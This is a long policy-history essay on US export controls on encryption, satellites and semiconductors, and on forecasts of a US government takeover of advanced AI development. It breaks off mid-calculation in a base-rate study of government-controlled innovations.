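The US government still controlled exports of encryption products, because it classed them as munitions. In the early 1990s companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computing time.

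In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible export control list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover keys. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. From January 2000 companies could sell products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a technical review, though not to a few embargoed countries.

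Publication had made export limits on encryption hard to enforce. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The rules restricted software on disks but not in printed books, so in 1997 supporters printed a new version's code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them into computers there. Foreign companies had also learned to write encryption software, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 products from 35 countries other than the United States.

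American software companies had good reason to complain about the export controls on encryption, which cost them sales without keeping the technology from foreigners. Online shopping also gave banks and retailers a reason to want secure products everywhere. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

The courts added pressure, although they never issued a final judgment against the rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, arguing that computer code is speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government announced its new export policy before those judges could rule. Another federal court had sided with the government in 1996, so officials might have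 won. The government had also begun loosening the rules well before the 1999 ruling, which suggests that commercial pressure mattered more than the courts did.

Because of the export controls, popular American web browsers came in a version with weaker encryption for foreigners for much of the 1990s, and many Americans used it too because it was easier to obtain. The weaker encryption probably made some foreign communications easier to read, but it left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many websites use obsolete export-grade keys.

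Public-key encryption was working by 1977, and the first major government intervention came in 1978, but rival governments have never agreed to limit its use. The closest they have come is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which set export guidelines and included Russia but not China. Each member decides how to apply the guidelines, which do not limit the encryption it may develop or use at home.

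### Satellites become munitions again

Congress tightened export controls on satellites just as encryption was leaving the munitions list. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed into a village shortly after launch, according to New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap*. Engineers from the satellite's maker, Space Systems/Loral, helped review the accident. Critics in Congress said their help could let China build better missiles, which use much of the same technology as rockets. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that put all satellites and related items on the munitions list, according to the Satellite Industry Association. The law took effect in March 1999.

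The move brought satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. These rules also covered foreign products containing controlled items, so a European manufacturer that used one controlled American part could need Washington's permission to export the whole satellite. *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*, an analysis by the law firm Milbank, explains that this led the European company Thales Alenia Space to market a satellite as "ITAR-free" and without American parts. Chinese rockets could then launch it. The label was partly inaccurate, because an American supplier had wrongly sold some controlled components as unrestricted.

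### How much business the controls cost

The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to a study discussed by CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to the study, ITAR encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to develop their own industries. New Space Economy reports a fall from 83% to 50% in the American share of the commercial satellite market. Other figures show that American manufacturers earned about $6 billion of the $11.5 billion earned worldwide in 2000 and $3.1 billion of the $10.5 billion in 2008, a fall from 52% to 30%. The starting shares are too far apart to describe the same market, but the American share fell in all three sets of figures.

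The evidence does not show how much of American satellite manufacturers' loss of market share the export controls caused. The late 1990s were exceptionally good years for these manufacturers, partly because two American-led ventures, Iridium and Globalstar, were buying dozens of satellites each for telephone networks. Both ventures later went bankrupt, and the telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002 reduced satellite orders generally. The euro fell sharply against the dollar in 1999 and 2000, which made European satellites cheaper. Boeing, which bought the largest American manufacturer in 2000, then had trouble with the solar arrays on its newest model. American companies would probably have lost some market share even under the old rules.

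The satellites without controlled American parts provide more direct evidence, because the new rules were the reason for building them. China launched only about half a dozen between 2005 and 2012, when operators worldwide were ordering roughly 20 large communication satellites a year. Those few satellites alone cannot explain a fall of 20 percentage points or more. Delays and paperwork also drove away customers who had no interest in Chinese rockets, but nobody has a reliable count of them. Manufacturers had an interest in blaming the rules, as British machine makers did in the 1840s. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, did not share that commercial interest, but he made a similar complaint in 2010, saying that the controls drew customers, scientists and engineers overseas.

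### The reversal of 2014

President Barack Obama could not reverse the policy on his own, as Clinton had done with encryption, because Congress had written the satellite controls into law. The White House pointed out that satellites were the only items on the munitions list whose controls the president could not adjust. By 2011 defence and State Department officials had told Congress that commercial communication satellites could, subject to conditions, leave the list without threatening national security, according to Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (2012) identified two types of satellite that were not purely military.

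The report also recommended that China and other embargoed countries not benefit from the change, according to Inside Defense. Obama signed a repeal of the 1999 controls in January 2013, the Office of Space Commerce announced. New rules in May 2014 moved most commercial, scientific and civil satellites to the Commerce Department's list, according to SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014), but China remained excluded. The United States had imposed and relaxed the controls without negotiating an agreement with China, much as Britain had acted alone on textile machinery.

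### When controls fail

A control stops working once foreigners can get the technology anyway, but it stays in force until the government lifts it. The limits on encryption were failing badly by 1991 but lasted until 2000. Satellite controls never kept satellites from China, because European companies could sell them, but Congress did not repeal the controls until 2013.

Publication did the most damage to encryption controls. Vermeer argues that knowledge is far harder to govern than physical assets, and an encryption program is knowledge that a computer can run, so publishing it amounted to exporting it. Satellites were much easier to control. The United States could stop a Chinese rocket from launching an American satellite, but it could not keep foreign satellites off the market.

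A control can work for a while if nobody else can supply the product. Because the United States controlled launches, it could set terms for the European satellite Symphonie, but this also pushed European governments to build the Ariane rocket. Foreign supply is therefore the most useful thing to check before imposing a control, though the control itself can change that supply. Advanced chips are harder to get from another supplier than encryption software, because far fewer companies can make them.

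Domestic companies helped determine how quickly a failed control ended. The software industry was large, growing and had customers in almost every other business. Satellite manufacturers were fewer, and government contracts gave them another source of income. The form of the rules also mattered, since Clinton could change the encryption controls by executive order, while Obama needed Congress to act on satellites. Donald Fredrickson had preferred guidelines to a law on genetic engineering partly because NIH could revise them more easily as scientists learned more.

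Leung develops a general model from aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and finds that states regularly try to keep maturing technologies from adversaries. The encryption and satellite cases show how such attempts can fail, but they may make failure look more common than it is, because companies that lose sales complain publicly, while a control that delays a rival may leave little evidence.

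## Semiconductors, 1986 to 2026

The United States has been ahead and behind in semiconductors, so its record helps show whether governments intervene because they lead or because they fear losing a lead. American companies dominated the early industry, then lost most of the memory chip market to Japanese companies in the 1980s. By 2022 they led in designing AI chips but depended on Taiwan to make them. The US government mostly used subsidies, trade pressure and limits on takeovers where American companies were losing ground, and export controls where they were ahead.

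### The armed forces as first customers

In June 1948 Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, showed its new transistor to the armed forces a week before announcing it to the public. The military could have asked for secrecy but did not. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. In 1962 the US government was buying nearly all the integrated circuits sold, at about $50 each, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 the average price was a little over $2 and the government's share had fallen to 37%.

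Nextgov's *Funding the future* credits these orders with driving manufacturers to make chips cheaper and more reliable. The armed forces wanted light, dependable guidance computers to compete with the Soviet Union, but no foreign chip industry threatened the American one. The government let companies sell to anyone in the West. By the mid-1980s the military bought only about a tenth of American chips, too little to steer the industry by purchasing alone.

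### The dispute with Japan

Japanese companies overtook American ones in DRAM memory chips in the early 1980s and in total chip sales in 1986. Their factories produced fewer defective chips, and their government had helped to pay for joint research in the late 1970s. American companies also accused them of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, often below cost. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, left the DRAM business in 1985.

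In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed a trade agreement on semiconductors. Japan promised to monitor its companies' costs and export prices to stop them dumping chips in the United States and elsewhere. In a confidential side letter it also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years, about twice their share at the time. In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan decided that Japan was not honouring the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

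Foreign companies reached the 20% share in late 1992. But the agreement also helped raise memory prices, which hurt American computer makers. Most of the American companies that had left the memory business never returned, and Samsung of South Korea was among the main beneficiaries. Japan was an economic rival, but also an ally that relied on American military protection. The agreement dealt with prices and market shares and did not limit what either country could develop, so it was a trade settlement rather than international governance.

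In October 1986 Fujitsu, a Japanese computer and chip maker, offered to buy 80% of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneering California chipmaker. The US secretaries of commerce and defence objected, partly because they feared depending on Japan for chips in military computers. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company, so foreign ownership alone cannot explain the objection. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987 without the government formally ordering it to, and an American competitor bought Fairchild for $122 million.

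The president had no convenient legal power to stop such a purchase until August 1988, when Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment. It lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security if other laws are inadequate. President George H. W. Bush first used it in 1990, against a Chinese state company that had bought an American maker of aircraft parts. Congress created the power out of fear of Japan, but it is now the basis of investment reviews that the United States applies mainly to China.

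### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987, after a Pentagon advisory board warned that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year, about half the budget, and the members paid the rest. They were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods, so the consortium soon concentrated on helping American suppliers improve chipmaking equipment.

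Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members of SEMATECH, the subsidized consortium, with other American chip companies. Members' total research spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to more of the research that companies tend to neglect because it also benefits competitors, and fallen if it let them share work that each would otherwise have done separately. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the second explanation. It also weakens the case for a subsidy, because companies have good reason to pay for a consortium that saves them money.

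*SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review, describes this effect as small and only marginally statistically significant. Lower spending also does not mean that SEMATECH failed, since doing the same research for less money is a gain. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* reports that the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 1992 that SEMATECH had shown how a consortium could improve an industry's technological position.

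American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993. Intel's success with microprocessors and Korean competition in memory explain much of that recovery, so SEMATECH was responsible for only part of it. Its federal funding ended in 1996 at its members' suggestion, and they kept the consortium going, as one would expect if its main benefit was saving them money.

### CoCom

While the United States was trying to catch up with Japan, it was also keeping chips and chipmaking tools from the Soviet Union through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which it and its allies had set up in 1949. CoCom eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Officials met in Paris to maintain lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell the most sensitive items to a communist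 country. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

Export controls were enforced unevenly. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. European governments often wanted looser controls than the United States did because their companies traded more with the Soviet bloc.

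CoCom helped allies guard a shared lead. It was not international governance, because the Soviet Union never accepted its rules and its members could build whatever they liked. Soviet engineers copied Western chips but remained years behind and struggled to mass-produce them. Poor quality control and central planning would have held them back anyway, so nobody can say how much of the delay CoCom caused. Its members dissolved it in March 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement later replaced it.

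### The controls of October 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, including advanced chips, and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A month earlier Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for American chipmaking. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) attributes that law to fear that China could come to dominate the industry. The American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to about 12%. Washington was therefore subsidising factories, where it had fallen behind, while preparing to restrict chip designs and tools, where it was ahead.

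The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the export restrictions on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the summary in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An exporter needed a licence to send China a chip that exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling China a version of its A100 chip with the same computing speed but slower connections.

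A year later the agency dropped the limit on connections. It now relies mainly on "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800. The agency also limited performance relative to a chip's area, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

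Under the rules on tools, suppliers need a licence to send American equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced logic or memory chips, and Americans need one to work for those factories. The rules on chips also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, including those that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures for Chinese designers.

American rules on chipmaking tools would have achieved much less without the Netherlands and Japan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had kept these machines from China since 2019. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding but did not publish its text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for the more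 advanced of ASML's older machines. Neither country's rules named China. The Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT (2026) considers the three countries' limits on tools a reason that computing power is scarce in China.

Domestic politics influenced these policies too. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, argues that these companies used talk of an arms race with China first to resist regulation and later to win subsidies and other support. But it also points out that the chip controls closed a large market to Nvidia, so the industry was not united.

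### Licences and payments

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. In May it abandoned a Biden rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, days before the rule was due to take effect. In July, during trade talks over Chinese minerals, it reversed course on the H20.

That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects that share as an import tariff. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they can go on to China.

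The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number shipped to American customers, bars exports that delay American orders, and requires an independent American laboratory to test each shipment. These conditions are meant to preserve an American lead. The payment gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that its officials once considered dangerous, and does not help preserve that lead.

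The sales have probably raised little money so far. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July a Commerce official told Congress that very few had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped sending them. Beijing was part of the reason. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* reported that Chinese officials had told some technology companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances.

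Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad. In November 2026 Washington began requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Operators already renting out that much have 90 days to obtain a licence or drop those customers. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

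### The stake in Intel

The government's stake in Intel, by contrast, came from the company's weakness. Intel had fallen well behind TSMC in making advanced chips, and the Biden administration had awarded it up to $7.9 billion to build American factories. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over Tan's business ties to China. Eleven days later the Commerce Department proposed taking shares in exchange for the federal money, and Intel signed on 22 August. According to *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a shareholder's lawsuit cites Intel's notes of a call with a Commerce lawyer, which record a warning of unpredictable consequences if the board refused.

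Intel received $5.7 billion immediately and can receive up to $3.2 billion more under a programme to make chips for the government. In return, the agreement set aside 433.3 million shares for the government, but Intel releases some of them only as it receives the later payments. The Commerce Department has no seat on the board and must usually vote as the board recommends. It can buy about 241 million more shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages Intel from selling them.

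In other ways the government's influence shrank. The original grants depended on Intel finishing factories and meeting production targets. The agreement made Washington a large shareholder but dropped those conditions, which had been one of its main means of making Intel build factories. The shares have also been volatile. They were worth about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November, according to Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*.

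The US government can influence a chipmaker without owning a stake in it. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a Chinese executive. US officials suspect that executive's former company of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, and the company said advice from senior US officials had reassured the board about national security.

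### Nexperia

The Netherlands went further with Nexperia, even though the Dutch company makes simple chips for cars and appliances. A Chinese company, Wingtech, had owned Nexperia since the late 2010s. The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. American officials then warned the Dutch government that more restrictions were likely unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to Jacobs in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*. In late September 2025, Washington extended the blacklist to Nexperia and other companies at least half owned by listed firms.

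On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister took the power to overrule Nexperia's decisions, citing the need to protect the supply of chips. In October a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang over alleged mismanagement. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda and other carmakers had to cut production. China lifted the block after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. In November the Dutch government gave up its powers as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

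Wingtech did not regain control, because the court had separately put the voting rights on its shares under an independent administrator. In February 2026 the court kept that measure in force and ordered an investigation, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026). By November the court's appointees were looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the latest Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China.

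Nexperia's Chinese operations have been separate from its headquarters for more than a year. Before the dispute, about 70% of the company's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan. The Chinese business has since rebuilt its own supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Dutch government acted to keep chips available in Europe but helped to split the company that made them. Dependence on an ordinary product and pressure from an ally explain its decision better than a technological lead or the fear of losing one.

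### Rare earths

China has also imposed export controls where it is ahead. In December 2024, after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in small amounts in cars, planes and weapons, and magnets made from them. Within weeks, shortages forced carmakers to pause production at some plants (Jackson, 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*).

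That October China announced a much broader rule. It would have covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Its design was similar to that of the American rules on foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended the rule the following month as part of a trade truce and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It has also suspended its ban on gallium and the other minerals until 27 January. But general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain in force, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*.

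The truce suspends some restrictions for a few months at a time but does not limit what chips either country may develop or use, so there is still no agreement among rivals to govern chips. The first integrated circuit was built in 1958, and the first major government intervention, export licensing through CoCom, came in the 1960s.

### Whether the controls widened the American lead

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Since 2022, about 72% of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to customs and production data in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's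 to 23 million, which means Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

The controls on tools and memory contribute to this gap. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. McGuire concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

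The evidence that the ban on selling finished chips has worked is weaker, because so many have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, although its estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the smuggled share at 22% for 2026 and the share rented abroad at 24%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. According to one American indictment, an inspector at a warehouse in South-East Asia saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which had gone to China.

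Smuggled chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, a markup like the one foreign mill owners once paid for British machines. The ban therefore makes computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies even when it fails to stop a shipment.

Huang has called the controls a "failure" that helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing within a few years, while Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Huang has an interest in selling to China, but some US officials seem to have accepted part of his argument. They allowed H200 sales partly because they hoped to slow China's move to its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's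 *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

When Washington offered the H20 and H200 chips, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, which suggests that this hope was mistaken, or at least came too late. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a priority long before 2022, as CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) notes, so the controls cannot have caused the whole effort. But they probably sped it up by giving Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia's products a reason to buy Huawei's and help improve them.

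The first reactions to the November 2026 rule are mixed. Huawei announced that its next AI chip would be ready nine months early, while several Chinese AI developers lengthened the time between new models from six months to a year or more, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German market report. Such an announcement is easy to make, and Huawei still has to produce the chips in large numbers.

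On balance, the controls have both limited China's supply of computing power and encouraged it to build a replacement, which is still small. Their effect on AI models is much less certain. Researchers in both countries put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, a small gap for such a large difference in chip production. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody has measured by how much.

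## Predictions of a government takeover of AI, 2009 to 2026

Controls on chip exports leave American AI companies privately owned. Some writers have long expected the US government to go further and take charge of the most advanced AI. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong discussed AI races between states in 2009. Later predictions range from a military seizure to a slow build-up of rules. Much of the disagreement over how likely a takeover is comes from different definitions of a takeover.

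### Confiscation by the military

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, about whether the government might try to prevent the creation of very advanced AI because of its dangers. They agreed that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

Tomasik, who quotes Chalmers, argued in 2013 that the armed forces would not leave AI to others either. He thought only very naive generals would leave AI research to companies for good. He expected the American armed forces to "confiscate the project from Google or Facebook" eventually, unless the military had secretly pulled ahead by then. He allowed three exceptions. AI might improve too suddenly for officials to react. Developers might hide their work, though better surveillance would make this harder. Or they might move to a country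 that would protect them, though other governments might not tolerate that.

Tomasik cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the military-funded network that led to the Internet, as evidence. These show that the US government can build difficult things when it tries, but none is an example of it confiscating a working private project, because it funded all three from an early stage. Closer precedents give his prediction less support. The Navy took over private radio stations in 1917, but Congress refused to make its control permanent. Congress responded to AT&T's first communication satellite by setting up another private company, Comsat.

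Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, had a different reason in 2015 for thinking governments would dominate. He wrote that once they became serious about superhuman AI, they would probably "out-resource any private company". That was a reasonable guess when AI research was cheap, but private investors have since put far more money into AI than he seems to have expected.

### Leung's three phases

Leung offered a fuller theory in 2019, with three actors whose goals stay the same. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from risk; firms want profit; and researchers want to pursue their research. Their power changes as the technology matures, because money and the ability to innovate move from one actor to another.

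| Phase | The technology | The state | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Basic discoveries with uncertain uses | Pays for most of the research | Mostly stay away | Make the main advances |
| Commercialisation | First products and foreign competitors | Becomes a customer and starts to fear the technology's spread | Supply most of the money and innovation | Turn to companies for funding |
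| Consolidation | A few firms dominate | Regulates more, often after an accident or misuse | Face more rules and public criticism | Lose influence |

Leung dated the emergence of AI from 1956 to 2012 and its commercialisation from 2013. By the later phases, the state depends on companies for technology it cannot build itself, but also wants to stop them from selling it to adversaries. The state has less money and expertise than the companies, but only it can make laws, so it uses legislation.

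Leung drew three predictions from this. The US government would use tools such as export controls to restrict AI firms and researchers. Firms would divide into those willing to work for the armed forces and those that refused. Researchers would lose influence. In 2018 Google had decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it, but Leung expected this to be an exception. Amazon went on selling facial recognition to the police that year despite its employees' objections, and Microsoft kept its contracts with the immigration authorities.

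Leung's prediction about export controls came true in October 2022. It was a fairly safe prediction, because the Commerce Department had announced in November 2018 that it was considering controls on AI. Leung also expected controls on AI software to work poorly, as they had for encryption. The US government concentrated on chips, which are much harder to copy than software. Leung had considered microprocessors as a case study but left them out, partly because she rated their relevance to security as low.

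Leung's model predicts growing government control of AI, but not ownership, partly because of the cases she chose. She studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and left out nuclear technology because it has few general uses. That excluded the one American case in which the state took ownership of almost everything. The exclusion makes sense if AI's breadth of use matters most, but not if its military potential matters more. Leung also refined the model while studying her three cases, so its fit with them is only modest evidence for it. She warned that the model could not predict exceptional events, and that tension with China might lead the government to direct companies much more closely than it predicts.

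### A government project or soft nationalization

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known prediction of a takeover. He wrote that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant a system that could do a decade's worth of human work on AI algorithms in less than a year. A country with such a system might gain a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner thought that start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies and that the US government would not leave them in control of it. He compared the project to the Manhattan Project, but thought the companies might work under government direction without becoming state property.

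Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues made a related forecast in 2025. They expected the government to partner closely with the leading American developer by 2027, and to control its key decisions about training and releasing models. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses both forecasts. Neither deadline has passed.

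Such predictions may help bring about what they describe. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Nobody has shown that the essay caused this, but a forecaster at the institute's workshop then cited the commission's advice as a reason to expect a project. The institute warns that overconfident claims about an American project could also lead other countries to start their own.

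Cheng and Katzke (2024) thought a new Manhattan Project unlikely. They argued that the original had no large private industry to absorb, whereas AI had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. A complete takeover might also have to include Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion. American politicians had mostly favoured private over public management since the 1980s, and they credited competition with putting the country ahead in AI.

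Cheng and Katzke expected soft nationalization instead. The government could place inspectors or directors in AI companies, vet their staff and customers, ration computing power, classify research or buy shares. It would begin with mild measures, add stronger ones as its security worries grew, and take full ownership only as a last resort.

One objection is that this argument treats AI as an ordinary industry. Officials who believed that superhuman AI would decide the balance of power might disregard the cost and the lawsuits. Congressional leaders showed similarly little caution when they funded the atomic bomb. The Cairo Review also says that total state control would depend on how Washington and Beijing perceive the risk.

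Cheng and Katzke argue that a frightened government would want control and could get most of it without ownership. This is persuasive as long as the companies cooperate. Ownership would add more if the government wanted to merge competing teams or if a company refused to obey.

### The case against a takeover

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both full and soft nationalization because he thinks governments manage technology badly. One of his main examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' routes and fares. In 1971 the economist Alfred Kahn argued that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to protect the companies already in it. President Jimmy Carter later put him in charge of the board, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer finds the same pattern in American communications, where licences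 and price controls protected monopolies, while newcomers on the Internet could try out ideas without asking permission.

Thierer also fears for free speech. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that a government with a similar share in an AI company could press it to change its models' output. He would rather deal with AI's problems through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. He also thinks state direction would weaken the United States against China, because private investment and competition put the country ahead.

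The history of atomic energy supports part of this argument, since Congress had to loosen the state monopoly to get a civilian nuclear industry. But most of Thierer's examples come from industries where the government regulated prices and entry, and he does not discuss the bomb, the Moon landings or the public money behind the early Internet. His argument is also about whether a takeover would be wise, so it makes one less likely only if officials agree with him. In 1999, Congress harmed the American satellite industry in the name of security.

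Practical obstacles are more directly relevant to the forecasts. Four of the 11 participants in the institute's workshop thought that very advanced AI might arrive before a slow-moving government had organised a project. Four also said that government laboratories were far behind companies, especially in talent, and the institute found no effort to catch up. A seizure could worsen the government's shortage of talent if employees resigned in protest. Congress would also have to approve enormous spending for the government to compete with the companies.

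The law is uncertain too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act, read literally, lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. People dispute whether a president could do this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

These obstacles count heavily against a government laboratory starting from nothing, but much less against a contract with a company that already has the staff and computers. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions a reason for companies to want the state involved. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found that without official help, AI companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models.

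### Counting past innovations

Some researchers have tried to estimate a base rate instead of relying on intuition. In one exploratory study, a research fellow counted how many of 27.5 important innovations from 1880 to 2023 the US government had controlled. Control meant making at least half of the important decisions just before the technology first succeeded. By this measure, the government had controlled 7.7 of the innovations, or 28%. The counts include fractions because some innovations had several inventors. The computer, for example, counted as one-third government-controlled.

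In the study's cases, the government controlled 35% of the innovations from the world wars and the Cold War, but 19% of those from peacetime. It controlled 38% of the costly innovations and 24% of the rest. The study counted an innovation as costly if its final developer spent a share of national output that would be worth more than $1 billion today.

Frontier AI is expensive, so the researcher gave the costly cases more weight. There were eight of them, of which the government controlled three. It also controlled 4.7 of the other 19.5. Counting each costly case three times gives:

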